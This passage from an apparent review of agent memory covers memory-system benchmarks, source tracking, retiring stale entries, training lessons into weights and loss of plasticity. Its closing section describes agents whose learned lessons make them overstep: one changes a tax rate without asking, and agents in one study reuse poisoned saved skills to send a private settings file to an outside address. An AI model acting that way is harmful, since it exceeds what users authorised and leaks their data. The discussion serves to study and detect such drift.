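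The names of the scores are a little misleading, because a system also loses plasticity points when it accepts an update but forgets who made it, so Mem0 did not necessarily refuse 71% of the valid updates. Scores for separate kinds of question are more informative. Graphiti and LangMem are close in overall accuracy, but Graphiti gave the previous value correctly 96% of the time and the current value 66% of the time, compared with 68% and 80% for LangMem. The billing agent would therefore send the manager's reports to the right place more often with LangMem, though it would more often know where they used to go with Graphiti.

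None of the six memory systems scored higher than a model that read each whole episode. That model answered 88.8% of all questions correctly, and A-MEM reached 88.4%. Plain retrieval of old sessions scored 68.3%, higher than four of the six systems.

The test is small, covers only English text, and uses dialogue that GPT-5.4 helped to write. Its four designs measure much the same thing, since a system that did well on one nearly always did well on the others. The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. When a weaker model answered from the same stored memories, A-MEM's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 72.8%, but only two neighbouring systems swapped places. Ding and Wu also built a second set of 40 episodes, with new kinds of facts and with dialogue from a different model. A-MEM and Cognee again came first and second and Mem0 last, although MemoryOS rose from fifth to third.

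### Who said it, and how sure they were

Ding and Wu examined every wrong answer about who had supplied a piece of information. In six to nine cases per system, the retrieved memory contained the source but the answering model missed it. In the other cases, the memory no longer contained the source, so no model could have recovered it. Mem0 had 20 of these storage errors, MemoryOS 13, Graphiti 11, LangMem 10, A-MEM two and Cognee one.

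So the two systems that kept track of sources were also the best at both updating memories and keeping them. The scoring partly explains this link, because questions about sources count towards both scores. But there is good reason to expect the link anyway. If the billing agent's memory contains "tax rate 19%" and "tax rate 21%" with no record of where either came from, the agent can't tell from its memory whether the change was official or a rumour.

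Some arithmetic shows how much the source can matter. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (a different Singh from the one who studied game-playing agents), describes a memory that gives each possible value a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. With two possible values, let *p* be the probability of the new value before a statement supports it, and *r* the reliability of that statement. Afterwards:

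new probability = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose *p* is 10% for both the chat and the 21% tax rate. The manager is a good authority on where to send the manager's own reports, so *r* is 0.95 and the probability that the chat is correct rises to 68%. The salesperson's rumour has an *r* of 0.5, so the probability that the 21% tax rate is correct stays at 10%. If the memory has lost the sources and the agent uses 0.8 for both, each probability rises to 31% and the agent rejects both new values. If both people then repeat themselves, each probability reaches 64% and the agent accepts both.

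Singh found the same pattern in a simulation. When a Bayesian memory was given the reliability of each statement, it always identified the current value, while the rule of using the latest statement did so 74% of the time. When every statement had the same reliability, the Bayesian memory did slightly worse than that rule.

In practice, someone has to supply the reliability figures. Singh also had a language model estimate them from the wording, giving "confirmed" a high value and "I think" a low one. On invented dialogues in which confident statements tended to be true, this method was 100% accurate, compared with 90% for a model that read all the raw statements. On dialogues where the confident statements were false, it got every answer wrong. Basing trust on the source avoids that problem, but it can cause the agent to discount true corrections from low-trust sources. When Singh capped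 the reliability of such sources and one of them gave true corrections, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

An agent can remember the rumour without treating it as fact. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) treats status as part of the update, so an agent can store a claim as unconfirmed until someone verifies it. The billing agent could store "A salesperson heard that the tax rate is going up to 21%; unconfirmed", keep charging 19%, and look up the official rate.

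An agent can discount hearsay when updating its memory only if the stored note keeps words like "heard". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and LangMem a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote it as a plain fact in every test, while a store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then asked five language models to decide on Alice's access requests. When the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it began "rumor has it", four granted none and GPT-4o mini granted 40%.

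Adding a source to the flat statement ("a user states") helped much less, and four of the five models granted about as many requests as before. So good updating requires a record of the source, but the agent also needs a procedure that uses it. The most effective procedure in Kwon's tests was checking a second source. Three of the models could check the note against an official directory, and they didn't wrongly grant any requests. However, the directory was always correct, and a real one may not be.

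A strict rule about sources can also make an agent reject true memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the sources attached to a memory may leave out some of the evidence for it. If a note about the manager's preference rests on two conversations but cites only one, an agent that checks only the cited conversation could wrongly reject the note.

### Retiring the old entry

After the agent accepts the manager's new instruction, the old preference is still in its memory. Leaving it there can cause errors, because an outdated statement can mislead a model even when the correction is right beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four statements each, including the current answer to a question, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers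 replaced one irrelevant statement with the outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for one model and 87.8% for the other. The current answers were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, so some of the errors may have come from the models relying on what they learned in training.

Dates can solve much of this problem. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. One model answered 98% of questions correctly when given only the current version of each fact, but 33% when older versions were listed below it. Showing the year of each statement brought its accuracy back to 98%.

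An agent that uses dates to choose between conflicting memories needs those dates to be right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found that their larger models (still small, at 4 and 8 billion weights) ignored a plain outdated note when a current calendar entry contradicted it. But the models often followed the same note when it was dated even one day later than the calendar entry. An agent could cause this error by rewriting an old note during a clean-up and stamping it with that day's date, so a memory should record when someone supplied a fact separately from when the agent last edited it.

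The alternative is to take the old entry out of use. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested this on streams of 160 tasks in which the tool that works changes without warning. Nobody tells the agent about the change, so it has to infer it from its failures. Success rates after the facts reversed were:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry in use | 0.21 |
| Replaces an entry when a newer method succeeds | 0.21 |
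| No memory | 0.31 |
| Clears its memory after failures | 0.80 |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted entries | 0.95 |
| TEPA with retirement switched off | 0.21 |

The first and third rows match the scores Bronsdon quoted when warning against complete logs. In the second row, the agent got stuck on the old method. Its memory saved only methods that had worked, and because the agent kept following the old one, it rarely had a new success to save.

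TEPA files each entry under a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and counts the later results that support it (*s*) and contradict it (*c*). Its estimate that the entry still holds is:

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *c* + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if *q* drops below 0.3 after at least five results, or if fewer than 34% of its recent results were successes, provided there are at least three. The second condition matters more for well-established entries. After 20 successes, *q* would not fall below 0.3 until the 49th contradiction, whereas two failures in the last three results trigger the second condition. Retired entries move to an archive that developers can read but the agent no longer reads. New evidence can bring them back into use.

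The loss from 1 to 0.95 comes mainly from the first few tasks after each reversal, before enough failures have built up. The loss is small, but the test favored a rule that reacts this quickly, because a correct method never failed by accident. If a correct method fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons, about 3% of groups of three results will contain at least two failures, and the agent will retire a good entry. A longer window would make this rarer but slow the response to real changes.

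Retiring old entries also did not always make memory better than no memory. In a separate test with changing user preferences, an agent that kept everything succeeded 14% of the time after the preferences reversed, compared with 84% for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that also tries out entries before using them reached 87%, but over the whole stream it only matched the agent with no memory. On a benchmark where the text states each new fact explicitly, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 0.89. The manager's instruction is similarly explicit, so overwriting would handle it, but the agent would lose the history it needs to undo a mistake.

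All these methods depend on recognising that two statements are about the same thing. When Zhou and colleagues gave TEPA the wrong key 20% of the time, its success after the reversal fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Murshed tested a common method that compares the wording of statements and overwrites the closest match. It ranked the current fact first for 86% of questions when every statement used a person's full name, but for only 51% when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Overwriting the wrong match destroys a good memory, which is another reason to retire entries instead of deleting them. The search must then take into account which entries are retired. Graphiti marks replaced facts as invalid, but its default search doesn't use the marks, and it ranked the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search prefer valid facts, that rose to 83%.

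Some updates never mention the memory they affect. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest the bicycle, but TEPA would find no conflict because "commute" and "injury" would have different keys. The best model that Chao and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026 handled 55.2% of such cases correctly. The change can also affect decisions that relied on the old fact. *PACMI* (2026) tests whether a memory system can follow the links from a fact to the claim it supports, and then to the decision based on that claim.

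### Letting strengths rise and fade

Memini, the design by Pattichis and Dovrolis that gives each link between concepts a fast strength *f* and a slow strength *s*, needs no explicit decision about what to retire. In their trial on 13 Wikipedia articles about COVID-19, they set the fast strength to last about two documents and the slow one about ten. With a coupling of 0.2 between them, each new document changes the strengths as follows:

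new *f* = *f* − *f*/2 + 0.2(*s* − *f*) + *I* = 0.3*f* + 0.2*s* + *I*

new *s* = *s* − *s*/10 + 0.2(*f* − *s*) = 0.7*s* + 0.2*f*

The input *I* is 1 if the document mentions both concepts and 0 if it does not. Starting from zero, a link that appears only in document 1 and a link that appears in documents 1, 2 and 3 develop like this:

| Document | One mention: *f* | One mention: *s* | Three mentions: *f* | Three mentions: *s* |
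|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Five documents after its last mention, the repeated link still has a fast strength of 0.10. Without the slow strength, the fast strength would have fallen to 0.003. Pattichis and Dovrolis report the same two figures as averages for links that came up at least three times and then dropped out of the articles. They measured only the strengths, not whether a model gives better answers with them.

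The rule handles the finance manager's case badly. Suppose documents 1 to 3 link the reports with email, and the instruction to use the chat arrives in document 4. The chat link starts with a strength of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for email. In document 5 it leads by 0.30 to 0.27, and in document 6 email is ahead again, by 0.18 to 0.13. With these settings, a single correction stays ahead only if it comes at least four documents after the last mention of the old preference. The rule also gives the salesperson's rumour the same strength as the manager's instruction.

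Both problems arise because the equations have no term for the source of a statement or for a contradiction. A designer could scale *I* by the reliability of the source and reset the old link when a reliable statement replaces it. The reset would have to cover both the fast and slow strengths. If it set only the fast strength of the email link to zero in document 4, the slow strength would rebuild the fast one, and the email link would overtake the chat link again by document 7.

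## Moving lessons into the model's weights

A developer who finds a stale link in Memini can set its strengths to zero. A language model has no separate strengths for each fact, so it is risky to store anything in its weights that may turn out to be false or go out of date. Some lessons may still belong in the weights, and several methods can add them with less damage than ordinary training does.

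### What an agent gains and gives up

Suppose the rule "ask before changing any tax rate" has been in the billing agent's default file for a year. Nobody disputes it, but the agent still overlooks it now and then. Training the rule into the weights would free the space it takes up in the context, and the agent would no longer need to read the rule to follow it.

Training might also help with knowledge that is hard to look up. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, accept that retrieval is a natural way to supply facts, but doubt that it suits reasoning and coding, where a model needs to learn from its mistakes and feedback. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, add that some patterns are visible only across many sessions. For example, if six invoices failed for slightly different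 reasons but all involved discounts, an agent couldn't identify discounts as the common factor from any single log entry.

Once a lesson is in the weights, developers can no longer read or delete it as they could in a text file. To remove it, they have to either retrain the model, which may disturb other lessons, or restore an earlier copy of the weights, which erases everything the model has learned since. Training therefore makes most sense as a stage after default loading, for lessons that have stayed true for a long time and that many sessions need. The current tax rate would be a poor choice because it can change. Developers should also keep the text of each lesson and the records behind it, because they will need both if they have to retrain.

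### Replay with stored or generated examples

Replay, which worked for the two-weight network, also works for language models. The developers write the tax rule as a set of training examples, mix these with examples of everything the model should still be able to do, and train on the mixture in small steps.

Most developers do not have the data their model was originally trained on, so they can have the model answer a broad range of prompts before training it further, then add those answers to the new training data. Anthony Robins described an early form of this method in 1995 and called it pseudorehearsal. The generated answers preserve the model's existing errors along with its knowledge.

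Lin and colleagues call replay effective but object that the more a model has learned, the more data it has to replay. Current models have also been through several rounds of training, and the replayed data has to cover what the model learned in each one. If that data is mostly encyclopedia text, the model could retain facts but get worse at following instructions.

### Penalties on changing important weights

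Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, uses the old examples only once, to find out which weights matter to the old tasks. After that, it makes those weights expensive to change. Training on the new task minimises:

total loss = loss on the new task + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

- *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight number *i*, and *θ*ᵢ* is its value when the old training ended.
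- *F*ᵢ is the weight's importance, known as its Fisher information. It measures how strongly the model's answers on the old tasks react to a small change in that weight. In practice, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight.
- *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty. At zero this is ordinary training, and at a very high value the important weights hardly move.
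- Σ adds up the penalty over all the weights.

The two-weight network shows a weakness of this method. Its weights start at (0.5, 0.5), and it correctly outputs 1 for A = (1, 1) but must learn to output 0 for B = (1, 0). The output for A is equally sensitive to both weights, so each has an importance of 1. With *λ* at 1 and half the squared error as the loss on B, training ends at (0.25, 0.5). The network then outputs 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, both off by 0.25.

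Replay found the weights (0, 1), which answer both correctly. The penalty blocks that solution because it treats each weight separately. Raising the second weight would make up for lowering the first, but the formula penalizes both changes. Training could reach the solution with a penalty that had a term for every pair of weights, but a model with 7 billion weights has about 25 billion billion pairs. The per-weight penalty works well when the tasks depend on different weights. If A were (0, 1), the first weight would have an importance of zero, and training on B could change it freely.

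### Small add-on weights

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Take a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter replaces it with:

*W* + *BA*

*B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The width of 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and takes more memory.

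An adapter gives developers back some control, because they can detach it if it causes trouble and recover the original model. But they cannot remove a single lesson from an adapter that holds a hundred. They could train a separate adapter for each lesson, but the agent would then have to retrieve the right ones for each task. Merging the adapters would avoid that step, but when Suri and Manocha merged one adapter per session, the resulting model answered only 1% to 4% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, the benchmark of questions about past chats.

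Freezing the original weights also does not prevent forgetting, because the adapter changes the model's output on every task while it is attached. A low rank may be too restrictive for some lessons. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) argues that LoRA fails to teach multi-step procedures. In its experiments, models learn from conversations that follow paths through a flowchart, such as one for an insurance claim, but never see the flowchart itself. The study compares adapters of rank 16 to 128 with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

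### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduce interference by changing only weights that the old knowledge rarely uses. Their model has a memory layer, a table of a million slots that takes the place of an ordinary layer in the middle of the network. For each token, the model looks up only 32 slots in each of four searches. Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The method, called sparse memory finetuning, therefore gives each slot a score:

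score = share of the current lookups that go to this slot × log((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1))

*N* is the number of background batches of general text, here 1,000, and *n* is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that receives 3% of the lookups for a new fact but appeared in every background batch scores zero, because the logarithm is zero. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups but appeared in only ten background batches scores about 0.045. Training changes the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

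The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, changing 500 slots for each fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions unrelated to the new facts. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they used LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning.

Part of that gap comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The sparse method used SGD, a simple optimiser, while the main results for the other two used AdamW. With SGD, the LoRA setting that learned most lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, but it learned less than the sparse method. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when every method used AdamW.

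A sparse update is also easier to reverse. The old values of 500 slots take up about a megabyte, so developers could save them before each lesson and restore them later, unless another lesson had since changed some of the same slots.

However, the method protects only what the background text represents. When the trivia questions themselves served as the background, the model forgot much more. If the background contained no examples of an agent refusing a request, the method could treat slots that matter for refusals as free to change. The method also needs a model with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting. With full fine-tuning, it found limited learning and a severe loss of mathematical ability. Both studies taught models facts, for which a text memory already works well.

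### Learning from the model's own attempts

The source of the training examples can matter as much as which weights change. In supervised training, a model imitates answers that someone else supplies. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, receives a reward for the good ones, and becomes more likely to produce answers like them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised training.

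The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised training, varying the settings, and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised training. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the other benchmarks.

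The researchers trace the difference to how far training moves the model's answers from where they started. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(new, old) = Σ new × ln(new/old)

Suppose the billing agent has two correct ways to deal with old test data. It currently runs the reloading script 40% of the time, restores a database snapshot 10% of the time, and does something wrong the other 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct actions, so their shares could grow in proportion, to 80% and 20%, which gives a divergence of 0.69. If the agent instead learns to imitate a colleague who always restores the snapshot, it will always do the same, and the divergence is 2.30. That is more than three times as large, although the agent always acts correctly in both cases.

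In a small network that classified digits, the divergence on the new task explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% with the new and old models swapped in the formula. The size of the weight changes explained only 58%, even when the researchers weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. Developers can measure the divergence without old examples, so they could stop training when it reaches a set limit. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why the relationship holds, or whether it holds for the largest models.

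Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from its wrong answers. To test whether this affects forgetting, the researchers trained a model only on the correct answers it had generated itself. This caused roughly as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. So the reduced forgetting comes from training on the model's own output. The researchers also worked out the set of correct answers closest to the digit network's original behaviour, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

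When an agent's successful sessions are used as training data, they count as the model's own output only if the current model would still act the same way, so logs from last year's version may not qualify. Reinforcement learning cannot teach behavior the model never tries. If the agent never guesses that the finance manager wants reports in the team chat, there is no correct attempt to reward.

### From software sessions to an adapter

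In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adapter could replace the summaries that coding agents write when their context fills up. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate ten software conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens, each followed by three more of similar length about the same project.

Claude read all four conversations three times and extracted facts. It then wrote 20 short dialogues about each fact, each phrased differently, for a total of about 18,000 per project. The researchers used these dialogues to train a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B. In the comparison, the system compressed its context to a sixth of its length, added the next conversation, and repeated this three times. Both versions then answered questions about the first conversation, but the one with the adapter did so without access to any conversation text or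 summary.

| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All 1,146 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Repeated summary and latest conversation | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter only | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full first conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The adapter did better than the summaries on all ten projects. Preferences, such as changing only what the user asked for, transferred best, and corrections, such as which library function to use, transferred least well.

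Repeated summarising is a weak baseline, though. The study doesn't compare the adapter with an agent that searches its raw logs, which was among the strongest approaches in the earlier experiments on text memory. The four conversations total roughly 240,000 tokens, which some current models could read in full. Claude also wrote the conversations, the training dialogues and the test questions, and graded the answers. The training dialogues had the same short format as the test questions, so the adapter was trained on a task very similar to the test.

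More importantly for an agent that keeps learning, Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter on all the conversations at each stage, so no adapter had to learn a second batch of lessons on top of a first. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% as the history grew. The study shows that an adapter can hold a project's history, but not whether it would stay accurate through a year of nightly updates. The researchers also did not test general skills or refusals. Developers would need to check both before using such an adapter, since training a model on its own sessions can weaken its refusals.

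In the same study, the usual signal for when to stop training, the average error per token on the test questions, was lowest after three passes through the data and then rose, which normally means overfitting. But the share of correct answers kept improving until the eighth pass. The average rose because the model was confidently wrong on a few tokens, while the median error kept falling. Stopping training when the average rose would have been far too early. This weakens an argument in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, which treats a minimum in validation loss at the third pass as evidence that longer training would not have helped LoRA.

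### Adding an adapter to a store of records

Suri and Manocha combine the two kinds of memory. Their system, CLAM, keeps the text of past sessions in what they call an episodic buffer and retrieves up to five passages for each question. It also builds an adapter, without any training at that point. A second network, which the researchers trained beforehand on synthetic conversations, reads the model's internal activations for each session and updates a fixed-size summary *Q*:

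new *Q* = (1 − *g*) × old *Q* + *g* × *x*

Here *x* is what the network extracts from the latest session, and *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the summary. The system also rescales the result. The equation is another form of the simple learning rule from McClelland and colleagues, with *g* as the learning rate. The network chooses a separate *g* for each part of the summary, so some parts can change quickly and others slowly. After the last session, the network converts *Q* into a rank-8 adapter.

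The researchers tested CLAM with three models on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. The last column shows how much the adapter added when the researchers put the correct evidence into the buffer themselves:

| Model | Adapter only | Buffer only | Both | Gain with the right evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.9% | 40.6% | 47.7% | 4.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% | 5.0 points |
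| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 47.7% | 55.3% | 0.1 points |

The adapter is a poor memory on its own, but adding it to the buffer raised the score by 7 to 11 points. It helped most on the 36% of questions for which the buffer failed to retrieve the evidence, where it added 12 to 15 points.

Suri and Manocha take the gains with perfect evidence as a sign that the adapter holds information retrieval cannot supply. That may be right for two of the models, but an adapter could also raise scores by making a model better at reading evidence or phrasing answers. Part of this adapter is the same for every conversation, so it could have this general effect. Testing each model with an adapter built from another user's conversations would help separate the two explanations.

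The results on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark with longer histories, are less certain. The adapter added 4.0, 1.7 and 6.4 points, but with only 173 questions, each gain could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was on the 27 questions that draw on several sessions, where correct answers across the three models rose from 7 to 23 out of 81. Knowledge in the weights should help most with questions of this kind, though the sample is small.

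Replacing the learned *g* with a fixed value of 1, so that each session overwrites the summary, lowered the adapter's score by at most 1.3 points. The drop may have been small because the network could still use the old summary while processing a new session.

CLAM's speed is easier to establish. Building the memory took about 10 seconds per conversation with Qwen3-4B, compared with about 200 for Mem0. Training an ordinary adapter directly on each conversation took 15 seconds, and it scored between 1% and 22% on a sample of LoCoMo questions. It had only about 18 training steps, whereas each adapter in the study by Dennis and colleagues had about 18,000, on many rewordings of each fact. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast suggests that a model needs many training steps on varied wordings of a fact before it can use a fact learned this way.

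### Google's sleep phase

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose a model that alternates between taking in new material and working on what it has already learned. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a blog post from October 27, 2026, presents this as a way for models to keep integrating new facts with less catastrophic forgetting. The model has several blocks of weights, some of which change often and some rarely. Before a fast block changes, the system moves what it holds into a slower one:

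1. It calculates the next change to the fast block but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the slower block.
3. It compares the current model with a version that has the changed fast block and the new weights. It trains only the new weights, until the second version answers like the first.
4. It applies the change to the fast block and clears that block's own temporary weights for reuse.

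Step 3 compares the two versions using text they generate, so the system doesn't need to store old examples. Much of the training uses the changed version's own output, as Shenfeld and colleagues recommend.

In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes synthetic training examples about new material, unlike the Anthropic process of the same name, which edits text. The system trains a separate copy of the model on a selection of these examples and rewards the model if the copy then does better on a test. This resembles a gate based on measured benefit, because the model is rewarded only if training on its examples helps. But if the new material is false and the test relies on the same material, the reward will favour examples that teach the falsehood well.

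In one experiment, models had to answer questions about passages they could no longer see:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also generates its own examples | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from the generated examples, as one would expect if models need varied practice. The lead over SEAL was only two or three points, and the gains in mathematics were also small. With Qwen3-8B, sleep scored 79.2% on a 2024 contest and the best rival scored 76.6%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

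The evidence on forgetting comes mainly from a test in which models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that only read the material in its context lost most of what it had gained, and a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. The version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Two languages are a short sequence for a system meant to learn throughout its life. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed, so a model that consolidates often enough could run out of them.

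(Another 2026 paper has the same title. In it, Lee, McLeish and colleagues describe a model that makes several passes over its recent context, writes it into fast-changing weights and then clears the context.)

### When a network stops learning

All of these methods aim to preserve what a model already knows, but a model that never changed would achieve that perfectly. Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn, which moves it closer to that state even as training continues.

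Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this by training an image network on thousands of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, whatever size of training step the researchers chose. They tested it only on the latest pair, so forgetting old pairs could not explain the decline.

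Performance can collapse even when the task stays the same. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk in an unchanging environment. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any input. When a unit doesn't respond, it contributes nothing to the answer, so training does not correct it and it tends to stay dormant. The remaining units had become more alike, and the weights in the ant's network had grown steadily larger.

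The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training except that at each step it gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights, much like those they started with. The network loses little, because it was hardly using those units, and the reset units can respond to new material. With this change, the image network kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks. A simpler method that steadily pulls all weights towards zero also helped in many cases. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

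These were small networks by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the sequence. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

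All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved at first and began to decline only after the seventh. Larger models began to decline later, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the delay. The decline also occurred when the researchers mixed the languages instead of switching between them. They found dormant units and growing weights here too, but could not identify a single cause.

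For an agent that learns a few lessons a night, this danger is probably remote. The 83-million-weight model had trained on 280 billion tokens before it began to decline. If the 18,000 dialogues in the study by Dennis and colleagues average 100 tokens each, eight passes come to about 14 million tokens, and an agent that trained on this much every night would need more than 50 years to reach 280 billion. This comparison may understate the risk, because similar dialogues every night are much less varied than text in eight languages, and the robot's collapse suggests that reinforcement learning can do damage sooner.

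Developers can check whether their own model is losing plasticity by repeating the Vietnamese test on it every month. They would train a copy on the same unfamiliar material for the same number of steps and record how fast its errors fall. A slower fall than the month before would be a warning, even if the model still passes every test of old skills.

Developers can also avoid the problem by training a new adapter from the stored records each time, as Dennis and colleagues did. A new adapter has no long training history, and developers can remove a false lesson by deleting it from the records before the next run. But training takes longer as the records accumulate. Training on one project's four conversations took an hour and a half on a data-centre processor and 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of conversations, an agent that has one such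 conversation a day would, after a week, need more than 14 hours on the consumer card for each training run. The developers would then have to leave out some of the old records or start updating the existing adapter.

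## Testing for drift in goals and behaviour

Developers have to notice a harmful lesson before they can delete it from the records. A lesson that makes an agent less careful is hard to notice because it often also makes the agent more successful.

### How a useful lesson lowers caution

Suppose a user asks the billing agent to correct a customer's address on 40 draft invoices. The agent asks for confirmation, the user replies "just do it", and the agent finishes the job. Three more users lose patience with its questions that month. A lesson then forms and takes effect in four steps:

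1. The raw records show four sessions in which the agent asked a needless question and the work went well once it stopped asking.
2. The nightly review distils them into "Complete the request without asking for confirmation". All four records support this, so the lesson would pass a recurrence gate.
3. The harness loads the lesson in a later session, where a user wants a lower tax rate for all hotel customers.
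4. The agent changes the rate at once. If it had asked, the user would have remembered that the lower rate covers rooms but not restaurant bills.

The lesson was true of address corrections, but the review dropped that condition. Some invented test results show how it could still be promoted:

| Test | Without the lesson | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests completed correctly | 41 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
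| Average minutes per request | 9 | 6 |
| Asks before changing a tax rate | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

A gate that measured only the first two rows would approve the lesson, and adjusting its threshold would not help. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two updates produce exactly the same task results, any rule based only on those results must accept both or reject both. In one of the paper's test environments, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of the agent's program earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but two of them displaced the sushi.

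In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace how unsafe lessons carry over into later tasks when agents save skills, which are written procedures for reuse. In their opening example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a script that sends a private settings file to an outside address.

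The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each went through 25 sequences of 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, and then did three harmless tasks in a fresh session where only the saved skills remained. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the fresh session, and 15 did harm there. Copies that saved nothing did almost no harm. Learning also raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so ranking them by usefulness would not have revealed the problem.

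Developers should check separately what a skill contains, whether the agent loads it, and what the agent then does. One combination wrote very general unsafe skills that the agent never loaded in the fresh session. A test of behaviour alone would have missed them, and they would have stayed in the library, where the agent could load them in a later task.

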